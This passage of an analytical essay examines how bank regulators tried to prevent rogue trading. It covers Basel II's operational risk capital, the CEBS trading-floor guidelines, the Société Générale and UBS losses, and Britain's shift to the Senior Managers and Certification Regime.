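Banks also needed their supervisor's approval to use the AMA. Under the Basel II rules, the board and senior management had to take an active part in overseeing operational risk, the bank needed a sound system for managing it, and the business lines and audit department needed enough staff and money to apply that system. The standardised approach carried the same conditions, but the basic indicator approach did not. A supervisor could therefore demand better controls before giving approval. Krawiec would answer that firms can satisfy such conditions on paper, which she calls "cosmetic compliance".

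Supervisors can also require more capital from an individual bank. GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk*, an opinion piece on the Committee's 2016 proposals, argues that this would be simpler and cheaper than trying to measure operational risk. An individual charge can respond to weak controls before any loss occurs, unlike a formula based on past losses. But the supervisor has to notice the weakness and act on it, and repeated inspections at Daiwa were not enough to ensure that.

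An outside insurer could in principle price the risk. According to Krawiec, however, ordinary fraud policies cover employees who act for personal gain and generally exclude rogue traders, who are usually trying to increase the bank's profits. For this reason, Barings' policy did not cover Leeson's losses. Specialist policies existed by 2008 but typically paid out no more than about £200 million, a small fraction of what Kerviel lost.

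### Why rare losses defeat the models

Supervisors can test a model of ordinary market losses fairly quickly. Suppose a bank's model estimates the daily trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. In a year of 250 trading days, this should happen two or three times. If the true probability is 10 per cent, it will happen about 25 times, and the supervisor will know within months that the model is wrong. Under the Basel rules, too many of these days automatically raise the bank's capital requirement.

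Supervisors can't test the AMA's once-in-a-thousand-years figure in this way. Even if the model is again wrong by a factor of ten, the chance of a decade without a year that bad is still 90 per cent.

One very large loss can also outweigh all the others combined. If a bank has recorded 200 losses averaging €1 million, one more loss of €4.9 billion raises the average to about €25 million and makes up 96 per cent of the total. The estimate therefore depends on whether such a loss happened during the period covered by the bank's records.

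Few banks had enough data on their own losses. Krawiec reports that when American regulators collected loss records from 23 banks in 2004, only four could supply more than 2,500 losses above $10,000. Data on other banks' losses were also incomplete, since losses as large as $100 million may never become public. Some banks relied mainly on experts' scenarios to fill the gap, while others did not use scenarios at all.

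The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the consultation paper that proposed replacing the AMA, draws on a review of banks' models and concludes that differences in their results had eroded confidence in capital ratios generally. An article in GlobalCapital argues instead that most banks' results were similar because they were guesses made under common rules, and that the guesses fell far short of actual losses. The article gives no figures, so the Committee's review is better evidence on how much the results varied.

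Both accounts favour a simpler method. Ames, a consultant who has worked on the subject since the late 1990s, also argues in *Bank capital for operational risk* for simpler and more stable capital rules until operational risk is better understood. He would lower capital requirements for banks that buy insurance. None of these criticisms shows whether the AMA made banks more careful, since the conditions for using a model can do some good even if the model measures risk poorly.

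### Société Générale and UBS

Société Générale and UBS both disclosed large losses after Europe introduced the charge. The Committee expected internationally active banks to use a more sophisticated method than the basic indicator approach, so both probably used the standardised approach or the AMA. Even if both banks had used the AMA, neither loss would be a clean test of it.

Most of Kerviel's unauthorised trading at Société Générale took place before an AMA charge could have affected the bank's behaviour. The trading went back to 2005, and the bank discovered his positions in January 2008. European banks had begun to hold capital for operational risk only in 2007, and the advanced methods did not come fully into use until 2008. Preparing for approval to use the AMA might have led the bank to improve its controls earlier, but any such improvements did not stop him.

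The UBS case is more informative because the concealment took place within the three years before September 2011, when Basel II was already in force. The operational risk charge did not prevent a $2.3 billion fraud at a large bank. But the case can't show whether such frauds would have been more common without the charge, because a bank that tightened its controls and stopped a rogue trader early would have had little to disclose.

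### Did operational losses fall?

*Operational Risk Capital* (Conlon, Huan and Ongena, 2020) provides the most direct test. All European banks became subject to the new charge in 2007, but in the United States only a small group of very large banks did. The study excludes that group and compares 69 European banks with 67 other American banks between 2000 and 2015. It uses a commercial database of publicly reported losses above $100,000 and gives more weight to the American banks that most resembled the European ones in size, profitability and sources of income.

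Conlon and colleagues found that losses at the European banks fell by up to 90 per cent relative to the American comparison group. The result held when they excluded losses from the financial crisis and the associated legal costs. When they repeated the analysis as if the charge had started in 2004 or 2012, the effect disappeared, as it should if the actual start in 2007 caused the fall.

Losses fell only at some banks, and the pattern does not suggest that the cost of holding capital was the cause. Banks using the AMA or the standardised approach had lower losses afterwards, but those using the basic indicator approach showed no clear improvement. Under the standardised approach, the charge depends on income, so preventing a fraud does not reduce it. Like AMA banks, though, these banks had to satisfy a supervisor about their management and controls. The researchers draw the same conclusion.

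An additional capital requirement should matter most to banks with weak capital ratios, but banks whose ratios were relatively weak before 2007 showed no clear reduction in losses. Conlon and colleagues suggest that these banks put off spending on systems and controls to protect their short-term profits. The Committee also did not intend the reform to increase total capital, which makes it harder to attribute a 90 per cent fall in losses to the cost of holding capital.

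Some fall in losses seems more credible to me than a fall of 90 per cent. Banks that qualified for the more demanding methods may already have been improving their controls, and the study covers a period in which the financial crisis affected Europe and the United States differently. It also leaves out banks that did not survive the crisis, some of which might have had especially bad controls.

The study also provides little evidence about rogue trading in particular. Conlon and colleagues found the improvement in losses with internal causes, but that group combines fraud with system failures, processing errors and mis-selling. McConnell, in *Modeling operational risk capital*, finds that the largest operational losses are fines that several regulators impose on many banks for the same kind of misconduct. A study of total losses may therefore mostly measure changes in fines. The European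 result held when the researchers removed the largest 5 per cent of losses, but it is then evidence about smaller losses than those at Barings or Société Générale.

Other research links losses to the quality of management without testing the capital charge. Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011), cited by Conlon and colleagues, found that American financial firms with stronger governance and risk management had operational losses less often. Curti, Fauver and Mihov (2023), in *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk*, used supervisors' confidential records for large American banks and found lower losses per dollar of assets at those with more socially responsible workforce policies. Well-run banks may both adopt better policies and lose less, so the link need not mean that the policies prevent losses. None of these studies isolates rogue trading.

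If the conditions for approval did more to prevent rogue trading than the charge itself, the Committee gave up the more useful part of Basel II when it adopted the current formula. Every bank can use the formula without first persuading a supervisor that its controls are adequate. Supervisors now have to demand adequate controls separately, through guidance and inspections.

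## What did supervisors tell banks to do on the trading floor?

The Basel Committee issued guidance on managing operational risk in February 2003, more than a year before it completed Basel II. In the guidance, published in German as *Management operationeller Risiken* (2003), the Committee expected a bank's board to approve a framework for operational risk, internal auditors to examine the framework, and managers to look for operational risk in every product, process and system. These principles apply to card payments and data centres as much as to trading, and they don't cover how to check a futures trade.

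The Committee revised the principles in June 2011 and again in March 2021 (AFGES, *Les principes de gestion du risque operationnel*, 2021). The 2011 version describes three "lines of defence": the managers of each business, a separate operational risk function, and an independent review. In 2014, the Committee reviewed 60 large banks and found that many had not yet fully implemented the principles. The Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2020), a global association of financial firms, welcomed the new principle on information technology in the draft of the 2021 revision, and the draft's clearer division of duties between the board and senior managers. The current text, which the BIS published in its consolidated guidelines on 1 January 2026, is still general. It covers governance, risk management, technology, business continuity and disclosure.

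More specific instructions for trading floors followed the Société Générale loss. In February 2008, less than two weeks after the bank announced the loss, the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, reported to the prime minister that some of the bank's controls had not worked and that others had worked but had not led to action. Her recommendations included monitoring the full size of positions, cash payments, cancelled trades and traders who took no leave. She also wanted heavier penalties.

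The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), through which national supervisors in the EU coordinated their work, covered many of the same points in its *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities*, published on 12 October 2010. The guidelines contain 17 principles: five on governance, ten on internal controls and two on reporting.

### Governance: who can challenge a trader

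CEBS's Principle 1 makes a bank's top management responsible for the structure of its controls. The Maltese regulator's version, MFSA's *Principles for the Management of Operational Risk in Market-Related Activities* (2018), gives this responsibility to the board of directors and senior management. The most important requirement is that different people trade, check the trades and settle them, a separation that Barings lacked. CEBS also asks banks to consider keeping traders physically apart from the back office, so that traders can't reach its computers, printers and documents when its staff are away.

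Separating the functions can create new gaps. If one unit confirms trades, another handles collateral and a third calculates profits, each may see only a small anomaly. The guidelines therefore ask banks to assign responsibilities formally and to have internal audit or another party check that the units together cover everything important.

Principle 2 concerns the culture of the trading floor. Like the Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance, it recommends that traders be away for at least two consecutive weeks, and it adds that they should have no access to the trading systems from mobile devices during that time. Somebody else then has to value their positions. The guidelines also call for extra checks when staff move between the back office and trading. Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli, the trader behind the UBS loss, both worked in support functions before they became traders, so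 they knew which checks their former colleagues carried out.

Under Principle 3, senior managers and control staff need enough knowledge, authority and incentive to challenge traders. The guidelines say that the pay of control staff should not depend on the profits of the business they check, since a controller who shares in those profits loses money by stopping a profitable trader. Under Principle 4, the targets and bonuses of traders and their managers should take operational risk into account.

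Under Principle 5, banks should look for fraud before they have evidence of it. They should work through scenarios, study past incidents and test whether someone could misuse a password or enter a false trade. They should also tell their supervisor about frauds and suspicious activity above a set threshold.

### Controls: where a false trade should fail

Principles 6 to 15 cover a trade from the trader's first instruction to its settlement. Principle 6 requires banks to record telephone calls, send trade details to control staff immediately and set written limits on what each trader or group may do. It also restricts trades at prices away from the market, which a trader can use to move a loss from one set of books to another or from one month into the next.

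Principle 11, on confirmation and reconciliation, deals with the simplest way to hide a position. In the first section's example, a trader buys £100 million of futures and hides most of them with a fake sale of £90 million. If he says he sold to another bank, a request to confirm the sale will expose him. So he needs a trade that nobody will confirm for a while, such as one that settles weeks later, one with another department of his own bank, or one he can cancel before the check.

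The guidelines try to block each of these routes. Until the full documents are ready, control staff at the two banks can confirm by telephone that a trade exists. A bank should match both sides of its internal trades every day if no collateral or physical settlement provides a check. Its daily reconciliation should cover cancellations and amendments as well as live trades. Banks should pay particular attention to unconfirmed private trades with no early payments and no collateral, because for some time there may be no evidence outside the bank's own records of whether such a trade is real.

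Principle 14 tells banks to monitor the gross size of positions as well as the net size. In the example, the bank's net position is £10 million, at the trader's limit, but its gross position is £190 million. When he doubles his purchases to £200 million and invents another £100 million of sales, the net figure stays at £10 million and the gross figure rises to £390 million. A limit on gross positions could therefore catch him even if the bank believes every false trade is genuine. It would work less well on a desk that legitimately holds large offsetting positions, because the limit would have to be high enough to allow them.

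Under Principle 12, banks should reconcile the payments an exchange demands with the positions in their books, because cash is harder to invent than a trade. They should trace any discrepancy to the trade and the trader. In the example, the exchange demands £5 million when the records show a loss of only £500,000. This check would have mattered most at Barings, where London kept sending money that did not match the recorded positions.

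Under Principle 13, banks should be equally sceptical about profits. A trader's reported result should be credible given his mandate and market movements, and control staff should investigate large entries that don't seem credible. They should also examine cancellations, late trades and the temporary accounts in which banks hold unresolved items. According to the guidelines, checking trading books only once a month may delay discovery. At Barings a month's delay could have been fatal, since losses roughly quadrupled in the bank's last two months.

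Several other principles make these checks harder to evade. Under Principle 8, traders should normally deal on the trading floor and during trading hours, and significant trades made after hours should count in the same day's positions. Principle 9 requires a record that lets the bank trace a payment to its trade. Under Principle 10, queries from outside parties about settlement or pricing go to people independent of the trader, because the trader might explain them away. Principle 15 covers access to computer systems. Principle 7, on contracts and documents, has less to do with rogue trading, though a trade with incomplete papers is easier to fake.

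### Reporting: what happens to an alert

Because checks are useful only if someone acts on the results, Principle 16 requires systems that alert managers to suspicious trades and to potential losses before they occur. Banks should also act on warnings from exchanges and brokers, and investigate every outside question thoroughly.

Under Principle 17, control staff should oversee the reports meant to detect operational risk and base them as far as possible on data that does not come from the traders. Otherwise a false trade can enter a report as independent evidence. CEBS also warns that middle managers may delay or filter information on its way up, and asks banks to track whether staff carry out the corrective action a report recommends.

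### What the banks objected to

CEBS consulted twice. The first draft, in December 2009, drew 13 responses. CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (June 2010) sets out each objection and the reply. Most respondents agreed with the 17 principles, but some thought the explanations beneath them were too detailed.

Banks said that a complete automatic record of every trade, from trader to outside party, would be very burdensome. CEBS replied that it had never required banks to produce one instantly, and the final text accepts a record that the bank can assemble on request. This concession seems reasonable for investigating a fraud afterwards, but a record assembled only on request won't reveal one by itself.

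Gross limits caused a more serious dispute. The British Bankers' Association (BBA, 2010) complained that Principle 14 strayed into managing market risk. Other respondents said that banks controlled gross positions by product or portfolio, and that controlling them for each trader was impractical. CEBS removed a reference to single traders from one paragraph and, after objections to real-time monitoring, asked for timely updates to the limits instead. But it still said that banks might set limits for individual traders, because rogue trading is usually the work of one person.

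Other changes gave banks more room to adapt the controls. Respondents doubted that national employment law would always allow compulsory leave, so CEBS accepted a "desk holiday", in which the trader may come to work but cannot use the trading systems. The first draft excluded the front office from the confirmation process. Banks pointed out that control staff sometimes need a trader's help to resolve a query, and the final text allows these staff to ask for help but keeps them responsible for the result.

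One objection to the guidance was that linking bonuses to operational losses could discourage staff from reporting those losses. CEBS replied that banks could offset this with appropriate controls, which left the banks to solve the problem. Respondents also said that tests with fictitious trades could themselves create significant risks. CEBS said it did not expect banks to run such tests regularly.

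The changes satisfied many of the critics. *Cebs responds to critics with new op risk paper*, a Risk.net report, says they welcomed a "substantial revision", and the French Banking Federation called the new draft a very good starting point. CEBS reported only eight responses to the second consultation. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, would have preferred a stricter text. In the *IOR Newsletter* (2010), it regretted that CEBS had not always adopted the more specific wording it had proposed to prevent common shortcomings in firms' practices.

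### What force guidance has

CEBS describes the guidelines as "neither directives nor regulations" and leaves national supervisors to apply them on a "comply or explain" basis, allowing for national circumstances. The binding rule behind them was Article 22 of the EU's 2006 banking directive, which required robust governance, clear lines of responsibility and adequate internal controls. To penalise a bank, a supervisor would therefore generally have to show that it had broken the national rules implementing this requirement, and the guidelines would help to establish what adequate controls look like.

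A guide can still have considerable influence on firms. AMAFI (2010), an association of French financial market firms, describes a French guide to good practice in risk management. The supervisor would consider whether a firm followed the guide when deciding whether it met the binding rules. A firm could choose another method, but it had to be able to justify the choice if the supervisor asked.

Supervisors check compliance with the European guidelines as part of their regular review of each bank, and discuss the results for international groups with supervisors from other countries. Examiners can easily inspect a policy or an organisation chart, but they have to do more work to establish that the bank matched its internal trades every day or that somebody investigated the mismatches. Written assurances aren't enough, as the Federal Reserve learned when Daiwa promised to separate duties but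 didn't.

National supervisors also adopted the guidelines at different speeds. CEBS first wanted them in place by the end of 2010, then extended the deadline to 30 June 2011. Belgium adopted them only on 10 May 2012, in the National Bank of Belgium's *Lignes directrices du CEBS du 12 octobre 2010* (2012). The circular keeps Belgium's stricter rules where they conflict with the guidelines, including bans on backdated transactions and on traders dealing for themselves or colleagues. Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada, had expected national additions of this kind. *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*, another Risk.net report, quotes him as saying that the text "leaves wiggle room". The European Banking Authority (EBA), which replaced CEBS in 2011, still lists the guidelines as final.

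### Société Générale: alerts without answers

The French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, fined Société Générale €4 million in July 2008, when the legal maximum was €5 million. It found serious deficiencies in the bank's internal controls and said that line managers' failures of supervision had continued through 2007 without the control system detecting and correcting them. The fine was less than 0.1 per cent of the €4.9 billion loss, which helps to explain why Lagarde wanted heavier penalties.

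The bank's own inspectors had reported in May that Kerviel's trading set off more than 70 alerts from mid-2006 onwards. He offset his real positions with false trades, often choosing ones that would not need immediate confirmation, and cancelled or replaced them when someone asked questions. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex asked the bank about his trading, and the bank's replies relied on his explanations. The inspectors found that control staff had generally carried out the prescribed checks but rarely went further when his answers were implausible, because their procedures did not tell them to.

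Some of the later guidelines would have addressed these weaknesses. Société Générale monitored Kerviel's net position but set no limit on the gross amount, a gap that Principle 14 is meant to close. He took hardly any leave in 2007, contrary to what Principle 2 recommends. Principle 16 would have required a thorough investigation of the Eurex questions. But the bank already had many warnings, and another would have helped only if somebody had refused to accept Kerviel's explanation.

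### UBS: a test of known controls

The UBS loss came to light in September 2011, less than three months after the CEBS deadline. It was only an indirect test of the guidelines, because the deadline was for supervisors and CEBS had said that it did not apply directly to banks. UBS was also a Swiss bank with a home supervisor outside the EU, although the British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was responsible for its London branch, where Adoboli worked. His concealment had begun well before the deadline.

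The case is a better test of the controls themselves, most of which were familiar long before 2010. Supervisors had known since Barings that combining trading with settlement was dangerous, and Lagarde's report had recently repeated the need to watch cancelled trades and gross positions.

Adoboli worked on a desk that dealt in exchange-traded funds, investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. He made large bets on share indices with real futures and entered invented trades to make those bets appear hedged, including fund trades with delayed settlement. UBS told investors that it was supposed to confirm equity trades settling more than 15 days after the deal, but that this control was not operating.

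The table compares the guidelines with the findings of the FSA and the Swiss regulator, FINMA, and with UBS's own disclosures.

| What the guidelines expect | What UBS had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation with the other party | A requirement to confirm equity trades with long settlement dates | The control was not operating |
| Daily matching of internal trades | Reconciliations between desks | They did not work effectively, and the system accepted internal trades with too little detail |
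| Detection of trades at artificial prices | No effective method | Significantly mispriced trades could pass |
| Enforced trading limits | Risk limits for the desk | The desk broke them without facing discipline |
| Profits that make sense given the positions | Daily information on profits and risk | Nobody investigated a large rise in profits that the end-of-day positions could not explain |
| Control staff who challenge traders | An operations division supporting the desk | Staff saw their main role as helping the desk to run efficiently |
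| Pay that reflects operational risk | Annual pay and bonus decisions | Adoboli received pay rises and bonuses despite breaking compliance rules |

Adoboli asked staff to suspend $1.6 billion of profits and losses, which kept the amounts out of the desk's reported results. Staff agreed without challenging the requests or referring them to someone more senior. The FSA said that these requests, together with the unexplained profits, should have led to closer scrutiny. Support staff who think their job is to keep trades moving will tend to treat a mismatch as an administrative problem and ask the trader to fix it.

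The FSA fined UBS £29.7 million in November 2012, reduced from £42.4 million because the bank settled early. It based the fine on two of its general principles for firms, which require them to run their business with due skill and care and to take reasonable care in organising and controlling it. The fine was about 2 per cent of the $2.3 billion loss. FINMA, which had no power to impose fines, restricted acquisitions and new business by the investment bank, arranged for an outside party to monitor the improvements, and considered whether UBS should hold more capital against operational risk.

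### Could the controls have worked?

One reading of the two cases is that the guidance was sound and the banks failed to follow it. The UBS case is good evidence for this. If a trader invents a sale to another bank, that bank will have no record of it, so asking it to confirm the trade will reveal the mismatch whether or not his managers trust him. A working confirmation control would have given UBS an early chance to discover Adoboli's false fund trades. Daily matching of internal trades might have exposed other false trades.

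The Société Générale case better supports the opposite reading, that written controls cannot work where managers don't question profits. Staff followed most of their procedures, which produced alerts, but they closed the alerts after accepting Kerviel's explanations. CEBS recognized this problem when it asked for control staff with the authority and incentive to challenge traders. But a bank can write that requirement into its policy without changing whom it promotes or how it treats an employee who delays a profitable trade.

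The evidence supports the first reading for checks against outside records, such as a confirmation from another bank or a cash demand from an exchange. It supports the second for checks that depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a profit is credible. Two large failures can't show how often either kind of check succeeds, but they do show that large banks were still not reliably suspicious of unexplained profits several years after Barings.

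Someone has to notice when even a mechanical check stops. During the consultation, CEBS received a proposal that banks identify "clear process owners" for each key process. In its final guidelines, CEBS asked banks to assign responsibilities formally and avoid gaps between control units, but did not require them to name an executive who must answer if a confirmation control stops running.

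## Why did Britain turn from firms to named executives?

When a regulator fines a bank, the shareholders pay. In a rogue trading case they have already borne the trader's loss, and the fine adds little to it, as the UBS case showed. The fine affects executives even less. An executive who owned a thousandth of UBS's shares would have borne just under £30,000 of the £29.7 million fine. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, observes that companies rather than individuals have mostly been held responsible for banking failures, and doubts that fining companies works as either a remedy or an incentive.

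Larger fines are less suitable for rogue trading than for misconduct that profits the bank. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) also recommended larger fines, describing earlier ones as "pitiful" compared with what banks had gained from misconduct. But a bank ultimately gains nothing from a rogue trader, so regulators can't use its gains to set the fine. A very large fine would also take more capital from a bank that has just lost a great deal of it.

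To penalise an executive instead of the firm, a regulator has to know which executive was responsible. Many large banks have a matrix structure, in which a manager reports to one superior for a line of business and to another for a country. Committees also make many of the decisions. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn wrote in 2015 that these arrangements had made it difficult for regulators to pinpoint responsibility. Leeson's several reporting lines had caused the same difficulty at Barings twenty years earlier.

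### What happened to Barings' managers

The Securities and Futures Authority (SFA), which then licensed British securities firms and their staff, brought disciplinary cases against several Barings managers. Some settled, including Peter Norris, chief executive of the investment bank, who accepted a temporary ban.

The government also asked the courts to disqualify former Barings directors from running companies. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, decided in 1998, the High Court disqualified three of them for up to six years. They were Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, Ron Baker, whose division included Leeson's trading, and Tony Gamby, who was responsible for settlements. None had taken part in the fraud. The judge held that directors may delegate a task and trust a competent subordinate to do it, but must still supervise the work and know the business well enough to do so.

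That principle suits rogue trading well, but the legal power behind it applied only to directors of companies that had become insolvent. It would not have covered the directors of a bank that survived its rogue trader, as UBS did.

The SFA also tightened its rules in the late 1990s, making a firm's senior executive officer answerable for how the firm organised and controlled its business. The FSA kept this idea when it took over from the SFA and several other regulators in 2001. Its rulebook required a firm to divide significant responsibilities clearly among its directors and senior managers, record the division and make the chief executive responsible for it. In principle, this dealt with the main complaint about Barings. But the duty fell on the firm, which could still share a responsibility among several people.

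### The approved persons regime

The FSA supervised individuals through the approved persons regime, created by the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A person needed the FSA's approval before taking certain roles, such as director, chief executive or customer adviser. Approved persons had to follow a set of principles. The seventh required managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business they were responsible for complied with the rules. The FSA could fine anyone who broke a principle and ban people it considered unfit.

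In practice the FSA rarely used these powers against senior managers of large firms. According to *Senior management responsibility*, a note by the compliance firm Comsure, its earlier cases tended to involve people who had taken part in the wrongdoing, officers with a clearly defined job such as preventing money laundering, or managers of small firms. In a small firm it is usually obvious who was in charge.

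The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the regime "a complex and confused mess". It mostly checked people before they took up a role and gave regulators little control over how they then did the job. It did not adequately define each approved person's responsibilities, and it left out many bank employees who could do serious harm, including many of those involved in the LIBOR scandal. (LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate based on banks' reports of their own borrowing costs, and several banks had submitted false figures.) Another parliamentary inquiry, into the troubled Co-operative Bank, described the regime as a "narrow box-ticking exercise", according to COVER's *Approved Person Regime inadequate says report*.

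### The Pottage case

In 2012 the FSA lost its best-known attempt to penalise a senior executive for poor supervision. The case began with a different kind of unauthorised trading from Leeson's. Staff on one desk of UBS's wealth management business had traded currencies and precious metals in 39 customer accounts without permission. RPC's *FSA's insistence on senior management responsibility tested before the Tribunal* (2011) reports that the FSA fined UBS £8 million for the weak systems and controls that allowed this. The FSA then sought to fine John Pottage, who had become chief executive of the British wealth management business in September 2006, £100,000.

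The FSA's complaint was that Pottage acted too slowly on the weaknesses. It did not accuse him of taking part in the trading, and The Independent's *UBS executive John Pottage challenges watchdog's £100,000 fine* reports that it accepted he had inherited the weaknesses and had taken steps to improve the controls. Several compliance problems came to light in his first ten months, and he had each one investigated. In July 2007 he ordered a comprehensive review of risks and controls. The FSA argued that he would have seen sooner that the business needed an overhaul if he had assessed it properly when he arrived and monitored it continuously afterwards.

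Pottage took the case to the Upper Tribunal, an independent court that hears challenges to regulators' decisions. According to the Law Gazette's law report, *Financial services*, the tribunal agreed with the FSA that the business had serious flaws in its operational risk framework, management information and compliance monitoring. To establish misconduct by Pottage, however, the FSA also had to prove that his own conduct had fallen below what was reasonable in all the circumstances.

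The tribunal found too little evidence that anything Pottage saw during his initial assessment should have made him "dig deeper". It found that his decision not to begin an overhaul before July 2007 was within the range of reasonable decisions, and that he had responded reasonably to each problem as it arose. According to Comsure, it mattered that neither UBS's risk and compliance specialists nor the FSA had concluded at the time that the warning signs called for a wider review. A chief executive could rely on such specialists if he took reasonable steps to probe and verify what they told him.

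The result seems fair to Pottage, but it shows a problem with judging executives by the warnings they receive. One of the flaws the tribunal accepted was poor management information, which makes warnings less likely to reach the chief executive. Executives at a bank with bad reporting could therefore have a better defence than those at a bank with good reporting, unless the regulator can show that they should have noticed the bad reporting.

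The FSA had more success against a less senior manager. In *Sachin Karpe v The Financial Services Authority* (2012), the Upper Tribunal also considered the conduct of the managing director who ran the desk where the unauthorised trading took place. Karpe was fined £1.25 million and banned from the industry.

### The Parliamentary Commission's diagnosis

Parliament set up the Commission in July 2012, after the LIBOR scandal. Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative MP, chaired it, and it had five members from the Commons and five from the Lords. It reported in June 2013.

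The Commission's central finding was that an "accountability firewall" protected senior bankers from blame for misconduct below them. When something went wrong, they said they had not known about it. The Commission thought this ignorance was sometimes deliberate, because executives understood that they would not be punished for what they could not see. If they could not claim ignorance, they said that everyone had agreed to the decision, so no one person was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects committed the crime together.

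It was also sceptical of the three lines of defence that the Basel Committee and many regulators had encouraged. It thought the system had blurred responsibilities and created a false sense of security, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front office. This fits the UBS case, where support staff did not challenge Adoboli's requests.

The Commission's main recommendations on individuals addressed separate parts of the problem.

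| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nobody answers for a particular activity | Assign every key activity and risk to a named senior person, who keeps the responsibility even after delegating the work |
| Regulators cannot discipline many of the staff who could do serious harm | Make banks check that these staff are fit for their jobs, and bind them to a common set of conduct rules |
| A departing executive leaves no record of known problems | Require a handover certificate for the successor |
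| Bonuses arrive before losses appear | Defer more pay, in many cases for up to ten years, and allow its cancellation |
| Regulators struggle to prove a senior person's fault | Make the senior person prove that he or she took all reasonable steps |
| The most serious recklessness carries no criminal penalty | Create an offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank |

The first two became the core of the SMCR, under different names. The Commission also wanted banks to recover part of any fine from staff's deferred pay, so that executives would share the cost with shareholders. It considered relying on a professional body for bankers, like those for doctors and lawyers, but thought an effective one might take at least a generation to build.

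Regulators could already impose very large fines and permanent bans, but had seldom done so. The Commission pointed to insider trading, where criminal enforcement had improved more because regulators had committed more time and effort to their cases than because the law had changed. By that reasoning, naming the responsible executive makes a case easier to bring, but the regulator still has to decide to bring it.

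### How much of the case rested on rogue trading

The Commission based its argument for personal accountability mainly on the near-collapse of RBS and HBOS, two large British banks, in the financial crisis, on the mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI) to borrowers, and on LIBOR. Very little of the argument came from rogue trading, and Barings and Adoboli had no part in it, even though the FSA fined UBS over Adoboli's trading while the Commission was at work. Hickman, writing again in 2023, also traces the SMCR to the financial crisis and LIBOR.

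These scandals differ from rogue trading in what senior managers could have known. At RBS and HBOS, the losses came largely from lending and acquisitions that senior management had pursued openly. PPI was an ordinary product that branches sold in large numbers, so an executive could have found out how staff sold it. A rogue trader deceives his employer, so an executive who claims ignorance may be telling the truth.

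The Commission's diagnosis still applies to rogue trading where executives had reason to ask questions and did not. Managers at both Barings and UBS did not question implausible profits, which fits the Commission's description of leaders with little incentive to find out what was happening below them. But a rule designed for executives who could see the problem will be harder to enforce where a subordinate has hidden it.

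### The reversed burden of proof

The Commission's most disputed recommendation was a response to the difficulty the FSA had faced with Pottage. Normally the regulator has to prove that an executive acted unreasonably. The Commission wanted the executive to prove the opposite if two conditions were met:

1. The regulator had already taken successful enforcement action against the bank.
2. The executive held an assigned responsibility directly relevant to that action.

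An executive who could not show that he or she had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failing, or to limit its effects, would then face a fine, a ban or another civil penalty. The Commission preferred this to a government proposal to presume directors of failed banks unsuitable for such posts in future. It thought the proposal would deter people from joining the board of a struggling bank, and would probably not have covered PPI, LIBOR or the rescues of RBS and HBOS.

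The change might have mattered in Pottage's case. UBS had already paid its fine, and as chief executive he would presumably have held the relevant responsibility. The tribunal found insufficient evidence against him for his first months in the job. With the burden reversed, gaps in the evidence would have counted against him instead of the FSA. But the tribunal said that his later actions "were reasonable steps", according to City A.M.'s *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker*, so he would probably have won that part of the case under either rule.

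There is a good practical argument for reversing the burden of proof. An executive knows what he asked, whom he asked and why he accepted the answer, while a regulator has to reconstruct this years later from emails and minutes. British law already reverses the burden in some other settings. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to protect workers so far as was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

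Reversing the burden of proof was open to a legal objection. The Commission had proposed it only for civil penalties, but a heavy regulatory fine can count as criminal under human rights law, and anyone facing a criminal charge is entitled to the presumption of innocence. Recruitment was another concern, and Shepherd and Wedderburn asked who would want to be a senior manager given the presumption of responsibility and the new criminal offence. Managers might also spend their time documenting their decisions for a future defence, which would not necessarily improve the decisions.

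The reversal could also have slowed enforcement. The regulator would have had to finish its case against the bank before using the new rule against an executive. It normally had only three years from learning of an offence to act against an individual. The Commission acknowledged that this might not be long enough and asked the government to allow extensions.

Parliament included the reversed burden in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, but it never took effect. In October 2015, five months before the SMCR began, the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversal. It planned to extend the regime from banks to the rest of the financial industry, including many small firms, and considered the reversal disproportionate for so many businesses. Critics saw this as a concession to the banks. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced the reversed burden with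 the duty of responsibility, under which the regulator must prove that a senior manager did not take reasonable steps. The FSA had carried the same burden of proof against Pottage, but regulators would now have a document setting out what the executive was responsible for.

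## What does the British regime require of a named executive?

The SMCR has three parts. The senior managers regime covers the small group at the top of a bank who each answer for a defined area. The certification regime covers staff below them who could do significant harm, and the conduct rules set minimum standards for almost all staff. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) both apply the SMCR to banks. The PRA supervises banks' financial soundness, and the FCA took over the supervision of conduct when Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013.

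Both regulators are cutting the regime back. In April 2026 they completed a first set of reforms, which needed no new legislation. Most took effect on 24 April, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). On 22 October they proposed a second set, which would end certification and let banks appoint some senior managers without prior approval. The National Law Review (2026) reports estimated savings for firms of about £2 billion over ten years.

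The October proposals depend on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would remove much of the regime's detail from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and let the regulators set it in their own rules. The government introduced the Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *The New Financial Services And Markets Bill*. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) dates the Commons version to 15 September, and on 27 November the Bill was at or approaching its committee stage there. The consultations close on 22 January 2027. The regulators expect to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and apply them about six months later, so banks must follow the existing regime until then.

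### Designated roles and approval

The regulators decide which roles make someone a senior manager. At a large bank these include the chief executive, the chairs of the board and its main committees, and the heads of finance, risk, operations, compliance and internal audit.

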